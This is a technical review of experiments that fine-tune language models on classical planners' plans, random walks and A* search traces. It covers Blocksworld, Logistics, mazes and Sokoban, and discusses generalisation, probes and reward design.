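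In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't cross a tile once it is painted, so a robot can easily trap itself. Heuristics based on delete relaxation don't detect these dead ends, because under the relaxed rules a painted tile still counts as free. The planner then spends its time searching them. LPG, the planner that produced PlanGPT's training plans, solved 93.5% of Tummolo and colleagues' Floortile problems in five minutes, while PlanGPT solved 99.6%. PlanGPT learned to avoid dead ends even though it trained only on the plans that LPG eventually found, in which the robots never trap themselves.

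## Gemini and Qwen2: tests on larger problems and new domains

PlanGPT was tested on problems matched in size to its training problems. In 2024 three other groups fine-tuned language models on planners' plans and deliberately tested them beyond their training data, on more blocks, longer plans or unfamiliar domains. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models.

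### More blocks and more packages

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, a relatively small Google DeepMind model, on plans from Fast Downward. Their largest training set had about 28,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. Two smaller sets had about 4,000 problems each, one with 8 or 9 blocks per problem and the other with 8 to 20. For each set, they tested the model on 500 problems and checked its plans with a validator.

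| Trained on | Tested on 3–7 blocks | Tested on 8–9 blocks | Tested on 8–20 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 blocks | 96.3% | 81.6% | 34.2% |
| 8–9 blocks | 96.0% | 92.6% | – |
| 8–20 blocks | 98.3% | – | 67.0% |

The accuracy of the model trained on small problems fell by about 15 points on problems with one or two extra blocks, and by 62 points over the full range up to 20 blocks. Unfamiliar size explains only part of this drop, because the model trained on 8 to 20 blocks solved only 67.0% of problems in that range. That model had about a seventh as many training examples, though, so training at that size can probably do better.

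The model trained on problems with 8 to 20 blocks did slightly better on small problems than the model trained on small ones, even though it had far less training data. Training sets should therefore include large problems if there is time for the planner to solve them.

Logistics, the domain with trucks and planes, showed the same pattern more strongly. A model trained on problems with one or two packages solved 99.8% of new ones of that size, but only 10.8% of those with three to five packages. After training on problems with three to five packages, it solved 63.4% of those and 98.0% of the smaller ones.

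Bohnet and colleagues describe the training plans as optimal but don't name Fast Downward's configuration. A Logistics plan they print as a prompt example is not optimal. It has 21 actions, including five flights by two planes, but one of those planes could do all the flying in three flights, which would shorten the plan to 19 actions. The model may therefore have learned from some plans that were longer than necessary.

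Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, separated the sizes more finely. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems that all had the same number of blocks, again with solutions from a classical planner:

| Trained on | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 98.0% | 91.9% | 65.8% | 34.0% |
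| 5 blocks | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 68.0% |
| 6 blocks | 74.0% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

The accuracy of the model trained on four blocks fell to 34% on six-block problems. Training on larger problems also lowered accuracy on smaller ones, as the six-block model solved only 74% of three-block problems, compared with 98% for the four-block model. Bohnet and colleagues saw no such drop, perhaps because they had four times as many examples and mixed many sizes in one training set.

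### Fewer problems, chosen for variety

Li and colleagues also asked how many planner-solved problems a model needs. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of them cost about 1,200 dollars, and random samples contain many problems that are nearly alike. Their method picks a varied subset in three steps:

1. Turn each problem into a graph, with a node for each block and an edge for each fact such as "A is on B". The start and the goal each get a graph.
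2. Sort the graphs into as many clusters as there are problems to select.
3. Take the problem nearest to the centre of each cluster.

They used graphs because ordinary text comparison misses differences that affect the plan. Swapping the blue and yellow blocks in a start state can change the whole plan, but it changes only a few words of the description, so a standard text encoder gives the two descriptions nearly identical embeddings.

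Llama-3-8b reached 99% accuracy on five-block problems with about 7,500 selected training problems, compared with about 20,000 random ones. Selection cut training time on an A100 GPU from 40 hours to 15. In a separate test on three to six blocks, selection raised GPT-3.5's score from 61.8% to 71.7% with 100 training problems, but only from 91.9% to 94.9% with 1,000. This smaller gain is compatible with a large saving in data, because when accuracy is already high, each further point takes thousands of random examples.

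The savings are real, but as with Plansformer, the space of problems is small. Ignoring block names, there are only about 2,100 different five-block problems, so 7,500 examples still amount to more than three for each. There are only about 230 four-block problems by the same count, so Llama-3-8b's results after 4,000 four-block examples are weak evidence of search, even though it solved 99.3% of test problems and found a shortest plan every time.

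A later transformer planner, described in *Planning with Transformers* (2026), needed far less data. Trained on as few as 30 instances, it failed on only a few Blocksworld problems, all of them harder ones. It used a different training method, a "chain of computation", and its standard test had a single stack of blocks. A version of the test with several stacks required more training data.

### What went wrong in the longer plans

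Bohnet and colleagues sorted the failed plans into three groups: those that violate a precondition, those that are executable but don't reach the goal, and those with actions that don't exist in the domain. When the model trained on problems with 3 to 7 blocks was given problems with 8 to 20, most of its precondition violations came early in the plan. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar, difficult problems overwhelm the model from the start.

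Some of the concentration of first violations near the beginning would occur even if the risk were the same at every step, because a plan can commit its first violation at step 30 only if the first 29 steps were legal. Showing that the opening is especially hard would require dividing the number of first violations at each step by the number of plans with no earlier violation. If that rate is highest at the start, it would fit the idea that the model can't do the computation the first moves require, and would be evidence against a slow build-up of errors.

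Bohnet and colleagues also observe that the model ties its actions to the step number. Failed `stack` actions and failed `unstack` actions never occurred at the same step, and they found the same correlation in the training data. The correlation follows from Blocksworld's rules, though they treat it as a bias that better data could remove.

The hand starts empty and holds one block at a time, so every executable plan grabs a block at each odd step and releases it at each even step. `unstack` can therefore occur only at odd steps and `stack` only at even ones, so a perfect planner would show the same correlation.

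The Logistics failures are more informative. These are the outcomes for 500 problems with three to five packages:

| Outcome | Trained on 3–5 packages | Trained on 1–2 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 317 | 54 |
| Violates a precondition | 57 | 180 |
| Executable, but misses the goal | 125 | 237 |
| Contains an invented action | 1 | 29 |

More than half of the failures after training on one or two packages were executable plans that missed the goal. A model trained only on plans with at most two deliveries may stop after two. Counting the packages delivered in those 237 plans would test this.

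### The same plans in a prompt

Fine-tuning isn't the only way to use a planner's plans. A researcher can also put solved problems in the prompt, followed by the new problem, and leave the model's weights alone. Bohnet and colleagues compared the two, using examples with 3 to 7 blocks:

| Model and method | Tested on 3–7 blocks | Tested on 8–9 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 S, 70 plans in the prompt | 12.4% | 2.3% |
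| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 70 plans in the prompt | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 S, fine-tuned | 96.3% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning beat prompting by a wide margin in Blocksworld, even though the prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is much larger. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning consistently does better, but their Logistics results include an exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with 30 plans for one or two packages, solved 11.3% of the problems with three to five packages, slightly more than the fine-tuned model's 10.8%.

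Small examples worked better in prompts. On problems with 8 or 9 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36.3% when the prompt had 70 examples with 3 to 7 blocks, but only 18.4% when the 70 examples had 8 or 9 blocks. With fine-tuning, the larger examples worked better, giving 92.6% compared with 81.6% for the smaller ones.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) later improved the results of prompting without further training. Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own plan by going through each action's preconditions and working out the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, the plan and the critique were added to the prompt for another attempt. This raised its score on problems with 3 to 7 blocks from 57.2% to 79.5%, still well below that of the fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S. Bohnet and colleagues left out Floortile, the painting domain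 on which PlanGPT had done very well after training on Floortile plans, because no existing method, including theirs, achieved more than trivial accuracy on their version of it.

### From 99.3% to zero

Huang and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested a wider range of changes. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 4,000 problems in each of eight domains.

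| Test | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| New problems like those in training | 99.3% |
| Problems with plans of 17 to 32 steps | 34.8% |
| Unseen domains | 0% |
| Obfuscated domains | 0% |

Independent errors at each step can't explain the drop in accuracy on long plans. Even if the plans in the first test averaged only four steps, a model that gets 99.3% of them right should get about 95% of 32-step plans right (0.993⁸). Something about the longer problems must have made each step harder.

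An obfuscated domain has the same logic as the original under different names, so `(stack A C)` might become `(whisper q7 q2)`. FF and Fast Downward don't use the meaning of names, so renaming hardly affects them, but it erased all of Qwen2's gains from training. A model that had learned to read the action rules in its prompt and apply them should have kept at least part of its score.

Plansformer had already failed on new domains, but each Plansformer model was trained on only one set of rules. Training on eight domains makes the rules more useful to a model, but it still didn't help with new domains. Li and colleagues also found almost no transfer between Blocksworld and Logistics. Their models scored at most 0.3% in Logistics after training on Blocksworld, and at most 3.1% in the other direction. In a larger 2026 test by Belcamino and colleagues, covered in a later section, scores were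 82.9% on ten familiar domains and 0% on two new ones.

One model can still learn several domains at once. Li and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of Blocksworld and Logistics problems, and in each domain these models did better than single-domain models in five of seven comparisons. The mixed models had twice as much training data in total, but the same amount from the domain being tested. Each new domain needed its own examples, and adding them did little harm to performance in the others.

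### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Huang and colleagues tried several ways to improve these results, including permutation, which presents the same material in a different order, and state tracking, in which the model writes out the current state as it plans. Both increased the share of plans that were executable but not the share that were valid, so most of the additional executable plans failed to reach the goal.

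The three-block problem shows how this can happen. If a model writes down the state after `(unstack A B)`, its output includes the facts "holding A", "clear B" and "clear C", which show that it can put A on the table, on B or on C. It no longer has to work out the state from all the earlier actions, so it is less likely to choose an illegal move. But all three moves are legal, and the written state doesn't show that only putting A on the table leads directly to the goal. Permutation plausibly helps in a similar way, by making the model depend less on where a fact appears in the prompt.

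In the version published in 2025, Huang and colleagues say that written reasoning mainly improves local coherence and often fails to make the whole plan valid. They still count executability as progress. For a robot carrying out the plan, however, an executable plan that misses the goal may be no better than one that stops at an illegal step.

Writing out states also makes the text much longer. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* tested models on 261 problems with 6 to 10 blocks, up to five more than in training, but excluded the models that write out states. Their outputs would have been about two and a half times as long as in training, so they could have failed because of the length alone.

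### A reward for resembling the planner's plan

Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the planner's plan was the method that improved both measures. The reward is 1 for a valid plan and L/n for any other plan, where n is the length of the planner's plan and L is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions that the two plans share.

Suppose a parcel has to go by truck to the airport and then by plane to another city, and the model forgets to unload the truck:

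```
   reference plan         model's plan
1  drive truck to parcel  drive truck to parcel
2  load truck             load truck
3  drive to airport       drive to airport
4  unload truck           –
5  load plane             load plane
6  fly plane              fly plane
7  unload plane           unload plane
```

The plan fails at "load plane" because the parcel is still in the truck. The longest shared run has three actions, so the reward is 3/7. The household-robot reward described earlier, which allows gaps, would give 6/7. Requiring an unbroken run makes it harder for a bad plan to earn credit from scattered matching actions, but one omission in the middle then removes more than half the reward.

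The order of independent steps matters even more. If twelve blocks start on a table and the goal is six towers of two blocks each, the reference plan has twelve actions and builds the towers from first to last. A model that follows this order but omits the final action scores 11/12, while one that builds the towers from last to first and omits its final action scores only 2/12, because no more than two consecutive actions match. Both plans are one action short of the goal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards a single reference plan.

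For this stage of training, they used a tenth of the test set of long plans, so the long test no longer measured performance on a wholly unfamiliar kind of problem. They also ran a control with ordinary fine-tuning on the same extra data:

| Training | Valid plans of 17–32 steps |
|---|---|
| Original fine-tuning | 34.8% |
| Further fine-tuning on the extra data | 37.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the extra data | 41.5% |

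The reward itself can therefore account for about 4 of the 7 points gained. After reinforcement learning, 51.3% of the long plans were executable, so about one in ten long plans was executable but did not reach the goal.

On unseen domains, reinforcement learning raised validity from 0% to 12.5%, but the model without it reached 12.2% when it had three attempts at each problem. Rather than teaching the model to transfer to new domains, the training may mostly have made it more likely to write plans that it could already produce occasionally. Belcamino and colleagues, who used a reward from a validator, saw no gain on their two unseen domains.

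Later reward designs rely less on the wording of one reference plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives partial credit for progress, as measured by VAL, and uses the reference solution only for its length, which it divides by. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would let the model raise its score by writing shorter, probably wrong plans. In *SLoSa* (2026), a verifier sets a range of rewards according to how the plan failed, and a distance computed by a classical planner ranks plans within that range. If that distance is the number of actions still needed, the two unfinished six-tower plans would get the same reward.

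## Shortest plans against random walks: what the model learns about the rules

A planner's plan leaves out the legal moves the planner didn't choose, so a model could learn to write good plans without learning which moves the rules allow. Patrick Emami, Nan Qiang and Peter Graf (2026) tested this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* by fine-tuning the same model either on a planner's plans or on random sequences of legal moves.

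### Three sources of plans

The model was Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The domains were Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks and a reduced form of Logistics with one plane, no trucks and 3 or 4 packages. The training examples didn't state the action rules, so the model had to infer them from the plans.

The plans in the first training set came from Fast Downward. Emami and colleagues call these plans optimal, but they mention only the planner's "heuristic solver", not its configuration, so some plans may be longer than necessary.

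The second set came from random walks. A program started in a random state, made two to five random legal moves, and used the final state as the goal. In such walks, a move often undoes the one before it, for example by putting down a block that was just picked up. The third set therefore used walks that never revisit a state.

The sets were the same size, each with about 22,000 plans in Blocksworld and 16,000 in Logistics, but they differed in other ways. Before the researchers reduced their number, the random walks had twice as many different goals as the planner's plans in Blocksworld and about nine times as many in Logistics.

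### Probes and rankings

All the models solved nearly all new problems of familiar size, so success rates could not show what they had learned about the rules. Emami and colleagues therefore used two other measurements. They stopped each successful plan at a random step and added every possible next action in turn, legal or illegal.

The first measurement uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the added action is legal from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the activations must already contain that information in an accessible form. Illegal actions often made up more than 90% of the total, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by labelling every action illegal. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the legal actions and raises few false alarms. This score was close to its maximum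 of 1 from the middle layers upward for all three kinds of training data.

The second measurement scores each action by the average log probability the model assigns to its tokens. The model passes at a step if every legal action scores higher than every illegal one. This is a strict test because with five blocks there are 50 possible actions, so if five are legal, the model has to get 225 comparisons right.

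| Training plans | Goal reached, Blocksworld | Goal reached, Logistics | Ranking passed, Blocksworld | Ranking passed, Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Walks without repeats | 99% | 100% | 36% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 99% | 9% | 4% |

Emami and colleagues conclude that a model recovers the rules better when its training data cover more of the possible states, but their ranking results don't fit this well. Walks without repeats cover more states than plain random walks, but the models trained on them passed less than half as often. The results fit better with how often the training plans include legal moves that don't help.

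### Good play shows few of the rules

Earlier experiments with board games had suggested the same problem. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a small transformer on 200,000 good chess games. Given the piece about to move, the model predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time. But when they checked as many of its top predictions as the piece had legal destinations, such as the top five for a piece with five, about 86% were legal on average. Toshniwal and colleagues expected such errors because players in real games choose "meaningful" moves and leave most legal moves unplayed.

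The three-block problem shows how large the effect should be. Suppose C is in the hand, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on C on B. The hand can stack C on B, stack it on A or put it down, and only the first of these makes progress. A model that matched its training data perfectly would assign these probabilities:

| Next action | Shortest plans | Random walks | Walks without repeats |
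|---|---|---|---|
| `(stack C B)` | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| `(stack C A)` | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| `(put-down C)` | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Any illegal action | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume walks of two to five moves, with each length equally likely. A walk from this state to the goal takes three moves, or five if it includes a detour, such as putting C down and picking it up again. A walk without repeats can't make that detour, because it would return to a state it has already visited. With a limit of five moves, it has to take the shortest route here, as an optimal planner would.

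Shortest plans give useless legal moves and illegal moves the same target probability, zero. A trained network never reaches exactly zero, so the ranking test compares tiny probabilities whose order the training objective doesn't determine. Emami and colleagues found that planner-trained models gave negligible probability to illegal actions and to legal actions other than the one they chose. A model could learn every rule of Blocksworld and still fail this test, so the scores of 9% and 4% don't show that the models hadn't learned the rules.

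Averaging over tokens may distort the ranking further. The illegal `(stack A B)` differs from the planner's `(stack C B)` in only one block name, while the legal `(put-down C)` differs from the first word onward. The illegal action could get the better average because it is more similar to the planner's action.

The probes suggest that the planner-trained models have information about legality, but Emami and colleagues don't report the same probe on Gemma before fine-tuning, so some of that information may have been there already. They also trained probes for individual facts about the state, which worked very well for whether the hand was empty and poorly for which block was on which. Yet whether `(unstack A B)` is legal depends on whether A is on B, so the model probably represents this in some form. The probes may have had trouble because most "on" facts are false in any given state, which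 leaves few positive examples.

### Random games and forced detours

Some evidence suggests that random data teach rules better, but it isn't conclusive. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on the board game Othello. The top choice of the model trained on championship games was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on random games. But the second model had 20 million games to learn from and the first had about 110,000, so the amount of data could explain the difference.

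In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models on either 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality games. They then had each model play against opponents that made only legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal one. Against an opponent that moved at random, models made an illegal move in 95% of games after training on random games and 82% after training on high-quality games. Against an opponent that played the moves the model predicted as most likely, the rates were 42% after training on random games and 51% after training on high-quality games. Random games had no consistent advantage when the number of training games was equal.

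Balogh and Jelasity took the starting positions from each model's training data, which favoured the models trained on good games. One of their most reliable models was trained on 16 million human games. An opponent that chose its moves to induce mistakes got this model to make an illegal move in 39% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

A similar test, in which the researcher makes a legal but useless move for the model and checks whether it can continue from there, would suit planning better than the ranking test. It doesn't penalise the model for assigning the move a low probability. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on driving directions in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks, and both wrote valid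 routes at least 96% of the time. When a program replaced 10% of their turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed a valid route in 8% of cases, while the one trained on random walks always did.

The random-walk model had a larger network than the shortest-route model and about thirty times as many training routes. These differences probably don't fully explain its better result. A third model had the same large network and was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, all close to the shortest, but it scored only 3%.

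The Manhattan result is stronger evidence of a real gap than a low score on the ranking test, since the model gets lost in places that good routes avoid. Emami and colleagues examined only steps from successful plans their planners had written, which are the situations those planners handle best. They didn't run a test like the Manhattan one.

### The order reverses on larger problems

Emami and colleagues also tested their Blocksworld models on 6-to-10-block problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests by Valmeekam and colleagues. Each cell below gives the share of plans that reached the goal, followed in brackets by the share that contained no illegal action.

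| Blocks | Random walks | Walks without repeats | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% (72%) | 53% (53%) | 59% (64%) |
| 7 | 0% (60%) | 28% (30%) | 31% (40%) |
| 8 | 0% (55%) | 6% (14%) | 14% (23%) |
| 9 | 0% (51%) | 2% (16%) | 6% (16%) |
| 10 | 0% (58%) | 0% (4%) | 6% (10%) |

The random-walk models were by far the best at ranking legal moves, but they solved none of the larger problems. Models trained on the planner's plans and models trained on walks without repeats did about equally well. The gap between 59% and 53% at six blocks means little, because the planner-trained models' results had a standard deviation of 27 points across three training runs.

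Plan length may be part of the reason for the zeros. The random walks had at most five moves, and any Blocksworld problem in which three blocks have to change position takes at least six. A model that had learned to stop after five moves would write legal but unfinished plans, and shorter plans have fewer chances to include an illegal move. This would explain why more than half of its plans had no illegal moves but none reached the goal. Counting the moves in the failed plans would test this explanation. But if the walks without repeats had the same five-move limit, length can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on them solved about half of the six-block problems.

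A model trained on random walks also learns to waste moves. This does little harm on small problems, where the goal is close, but on large ones the model has to keep making progress for many steps, and plain random walks contain few examples of that.

On the larger problems, the random-walk models' probabilities also stopped separating legal from illegal actions, so their 80% on the ranking test applied only to familiar sizes. The planner-trained models broke the rules more often as the number of blocks grew. These violations are better evidence of a weakness than those models' ranking scores, because the illegal action was the model's first choice.

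The probes could still tell legal from illegal actions on the larger problems, for every kind of training. So the models wrote illegal actions even though their activations contained information that could have ruled them out. Balogh and Jelasity found something similar in chess when they used a probe to reconstruct the board from the activations of the model trained on 16 million human games, while an opponent tried to make the reconstruction go wrong. The reconstructed board ruled out about 81% of the illegal moves the model made. In Othello, however, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, and the predicted moves changed to match. Models seem to differ in whether they use such information, and Emami and colleagues did not try such a change on their planners.

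### Would a mixture work?

Training on both planner plans and random walks would show the model how to reach a goal and what else is legal. In the example with C in the hand, an equal mixture would put about 94% of the probability on `(stack C B)` and divide the rest between the two other legal moves. A model that always writes the most likely action would still write the same plan, but the random walks would train it to rank useless legal moves above illegal ones.

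The walks could also teach the model to wander or stop early. Labeling each example at the start as a plan or a walk might help the model keep the two apart. The walks should also be as long as the plans, so that the model doesn't learn a misleading limit on length.

Several experiments come close to this comparison. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a fixed set of paths through four-block Blocksworld can leave some legal moves unlearned. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) adds every possible single move to its Blocksworld training paths for this reason. All the models it compares trained on those moves, so its results don't show how much the moves helped.

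In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer to predict the state of a small Rubik's Cube after random moves, then fine-tuned it on optimal solutions. The transformer solved more cubes than a model trained only on the solutions, and it also gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on hard cubes. But some of the improvement may be due to the extra training it received in the first stage.

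In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed other actions at each state in an expert demonstration, and the environment carried them out. The model trained on predicting the results before it learned to imitate the expert. In ALFWorld, a household text game, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 80.5% to 85.9% on familiar kinds of game and from 63.3% to 78.1% on unfamiliar ones, with the same number of training steps. Two other models gained 3 and 6 points on the unfamiliar games.

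In that experiment, the model itself chose the alternatives, which are more relevant than random moves because they include the mistakes it is likely to make. A trainer with a PDDL domain could produce the same data with little computation, since a program can compute the result of any legal action and identify the precondition that an illegal one violates. None of these experiments added such data to Fast Downward's plans and then tested the model on larger problems.

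## Searchformer: training on the record of a search

Random walks show a model the legal moves that a planner's plans leave out, but not why the planner didn't use them. A record of the planner's search at least includes the moves it tried and abandoned. In *Beyond A** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers to write out a whole A* search before the plan, and called the final version Searchformer. The searches came from a simple A* program for mazes and small Sokoban puzzles, not from FF or Fast Downward.

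### A search written as tokens

In a maze, a state is just the cell the agent is in, and A*'s estimate of the distance to the goal is the number of moves it would take if there were no walls. The program logs a `create` line when it adds a cell to the list of cells to explore, and a `close` line when it takes a cell off the list and explores it. Each line gives the cell's two coordinates, its cost from the start and its estimate. In this small maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall:

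```
y=2    .    .    .
y=1    .    #    G
y=0    S    .    #
      x=0  x=1  x=2

create 0 0 c0 c3        close  0 2 c2 c3
close  0 0 c0 c3        create 1 2 c3 c2
create 1 0 c1 c2        close  1 2 c3 c2
create 0 1 c1 c2        create 2 2 c4 c1
close  1 0 c1 c2        close  2 2 c4 c1
close  0 1 c1 c2        create 2 1 c5 c0
create 0 2 c2 c3        close  2 1 c5 c0

plan 0 0  plan 0 1  plan 0 2  plan 1 2  plan 2 2  plan 2 1
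```

The trace runs down the left column and then the right. The cell to the right of the start is a dead end, so after closing it in the fifth line, A* has no new cell to create. The plan takes 18 tokens and the trace another 70.

The model has to predict every token of the trace and the plan. Lehnert and colleagues designed the format so that the correct next token always follows from the text so far. To write a `close` line, the model has to find the open cell with the lowest total of cost and estimate, and to write a `create` line, it has to find a neighbouring cell without a wall. Both are much easier than choosing the first move directly from the maze. Writing the plan takes more steps, because the plan begins at the start cell. To pick (0, 1) over (1, 0), the model has to follow the trace back from the goal, going from each created cell to the one A* had just closed.

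### Traces against plans alone

In one test, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had only one correct output. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace-trained models wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake. If errors were independent, this would require at least 99.99% accuracy per token. Models can therefore write long outputs correctly when each step is easy to work out from the text before it.

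In another test, A* broke ties at random. The researchers drew 64 outputs per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, give results for models with 15 million weights, each trained on 100,000 mazes:

| Maze | Trained on plans only | Trained on traces and plans | Average trace written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 tokens |
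| 20 × 20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 tokens |
| 25 × 25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 tokens |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |

The trace-trained and plan-only models had the same number of weights and trained on the same number of mazes, but sequences with a trace are about ten times as long. The trace-trained models therefore trained on far more tokens and did far more computation per answer. In Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, plan-only models matched the weakest trace-trained model only when the training set was large. Making the plan-only network bigger helped little when data were scarce.

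Sokoban is harder. A worker has to push two boxes onto two docks in a 7 × 7 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These are the results on 200 new puzzles, again with 64 outputs each:

| Weights | Training | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plans only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Traces and plans | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | The same, then three rounds on shorter traces | 95.5% | 93.7% |
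| 175 million | Plans only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Traces and plans | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plans only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Traces added only 3 or 4 percentage points to the share of shortest plans. They did not help the 175-million-weight model solve more puzzles. One reason may be that Lehnert and colleagues left out puzzles with traces longer than 10,000 tokens, which are probably the ones that need the most search.

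### Fewer steps than the teacher

In each of the three extra rounds, the trained model generated 32 outputs for every training puzzle. If the shortest output with an optimal plan was shorter than A*'s, it replaced the A* trace in the training set. The model then trained on the new set for another 10,000 steps. After three rounds, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s on the puzzles it solved optimally. Nearly all the improvement in plans came in the first round.

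Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model discovered a more efficient way to search. But with a given heuristic, A* has to explore every state whose total is below the optimal cost, so its searches can differ only in how they break ties. Keeping the shortest of 32 outputs favours lucky choices among ties. To produce a trace shorter than the shortest possible A* search, the model must leave states out. It might do this because it has learned to estimate better which states are useless, or because it has stopped writing down part of the work. Lehnert and colleagues kept an output if its plan was optimal, whether or not the trace was a proper search, so their results can't separate these explanations. A shorter trace also doesn't mean that the model needs less computation than A*, since every token takes a full pass through the network.

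### Why not Fast Downward's own trace?

Even in a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes, some Sokoban traces reached almost 100,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues warn that trace length may grow exponentially with plan length. A Blocksworld state also takes more tokens to write than a maze cell. A* with LM-cut explored 13,162 states to find a 30-step plan for the nine-block problem mentioned earlier. If each `close` line had one token for the word, nine for what each block stands on and two for the numbers, those lines alone would take about 158,000 tokens, for a plan of at most 90 tokens. For the satellite problem on which Fast Downward listed 107 million states, even five tokens per state would add up to more than half a billion tokens.

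The heuristic estimates in the trace are another obstacle. In a maze, the model can get the estimate by subtracting coordinates, but FF's and LM-cut's estimates each take a much longer computation. If the trace gives only the number, the model has to do that computation on every line without writing out the steps, which is the problem the trace was meant to solve. If the trace includes the computation, it becomes many times longer.

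A better heuristic shortens the trace but makes each choice harder to derive from the text. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) found signs of this trade-off in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, where they fine-tuned small Llama models on searches for logical proofs. On problems with a small search space, A* traces worked better than traces from a search without a heuristic. On a second dataset with a much larger space, traces from the search without a heuristic gave the highest accuracy, and traces guided by the exact remaining distance did poorly. They expect that more data would help with the exact-distance traces.

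### Failed searches and incomplete traces

In Searchformer's training data, every search ends at the goal. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also used searches that fail. The task was Countdown, a game where players combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach 18 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). Gandhi, Lee and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with twelve simple strategies, and only 57% of the searches reached the target. A model trained from scratch on these searches, including their mistakes and backtracking, solved 51.3% of new games, compared with 25.7% for the same network trained on 500,000 optimal solutions.

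The comparison favours the search-trained model because it can try many combinations in one output, while the other model gets a single attempt. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to continue after a wrong turn. Further training that favoured successful searches added 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 4% of the games that none of the twelve strategies had solved. Length soon becomes a problem here too, since a search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens.

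Su and colleagues instead removed parts of the A* trace. For each training example, their program chose at random between five versions:

1. the full trace
2. the trace without its `close` lines
3. the same, also without the costs and estimates
4. the same, also without 30% of the `create` lines
5. no trace, only the plan

The resulting model, Dualformer, found a shortest path in 97.6% of 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 93.3% for the model trained on full traces. Its traces averaged 854 tokens instead of 1,538. When a control token made Dualformer skip the trace and write the plan directly, it found a shortest path in 80.0% of the mazes, compared with 30.0% for the model trained only on plans. Much of the benefit of training on traces therefore remained when the model wrote no trace.

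However, Dualformer did not learn A* in a general form. A version trained on 20 × 20 mazes with 30% to 50% walls solved none of the test mazes with 10% or 20% walls. Su and colleagues suspect that it failed because these mazes have shorter descriptions.

### Right plans after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, checked the traces as well as the plans. Their validator replays each trace line by line and rejects the trace if, for example, a line explores a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or if the search leads to a different path from the plan. The checks they list don't include whether the search always took the cell with the lowest estimated total path length, so even a valid trace may not be an exact A* search.

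They trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One network learned from tree mazes, which have exactly one route between any two cells, and another from mazes with random walls, as in Searchformer. On new tree mazes, 79.9% of the first network's plans were correct, and 97.7% of those had a valid trace. On new random-wall mazes, 56.2% of the second network's plans were correct, and 81.1% of those had a valid trace.

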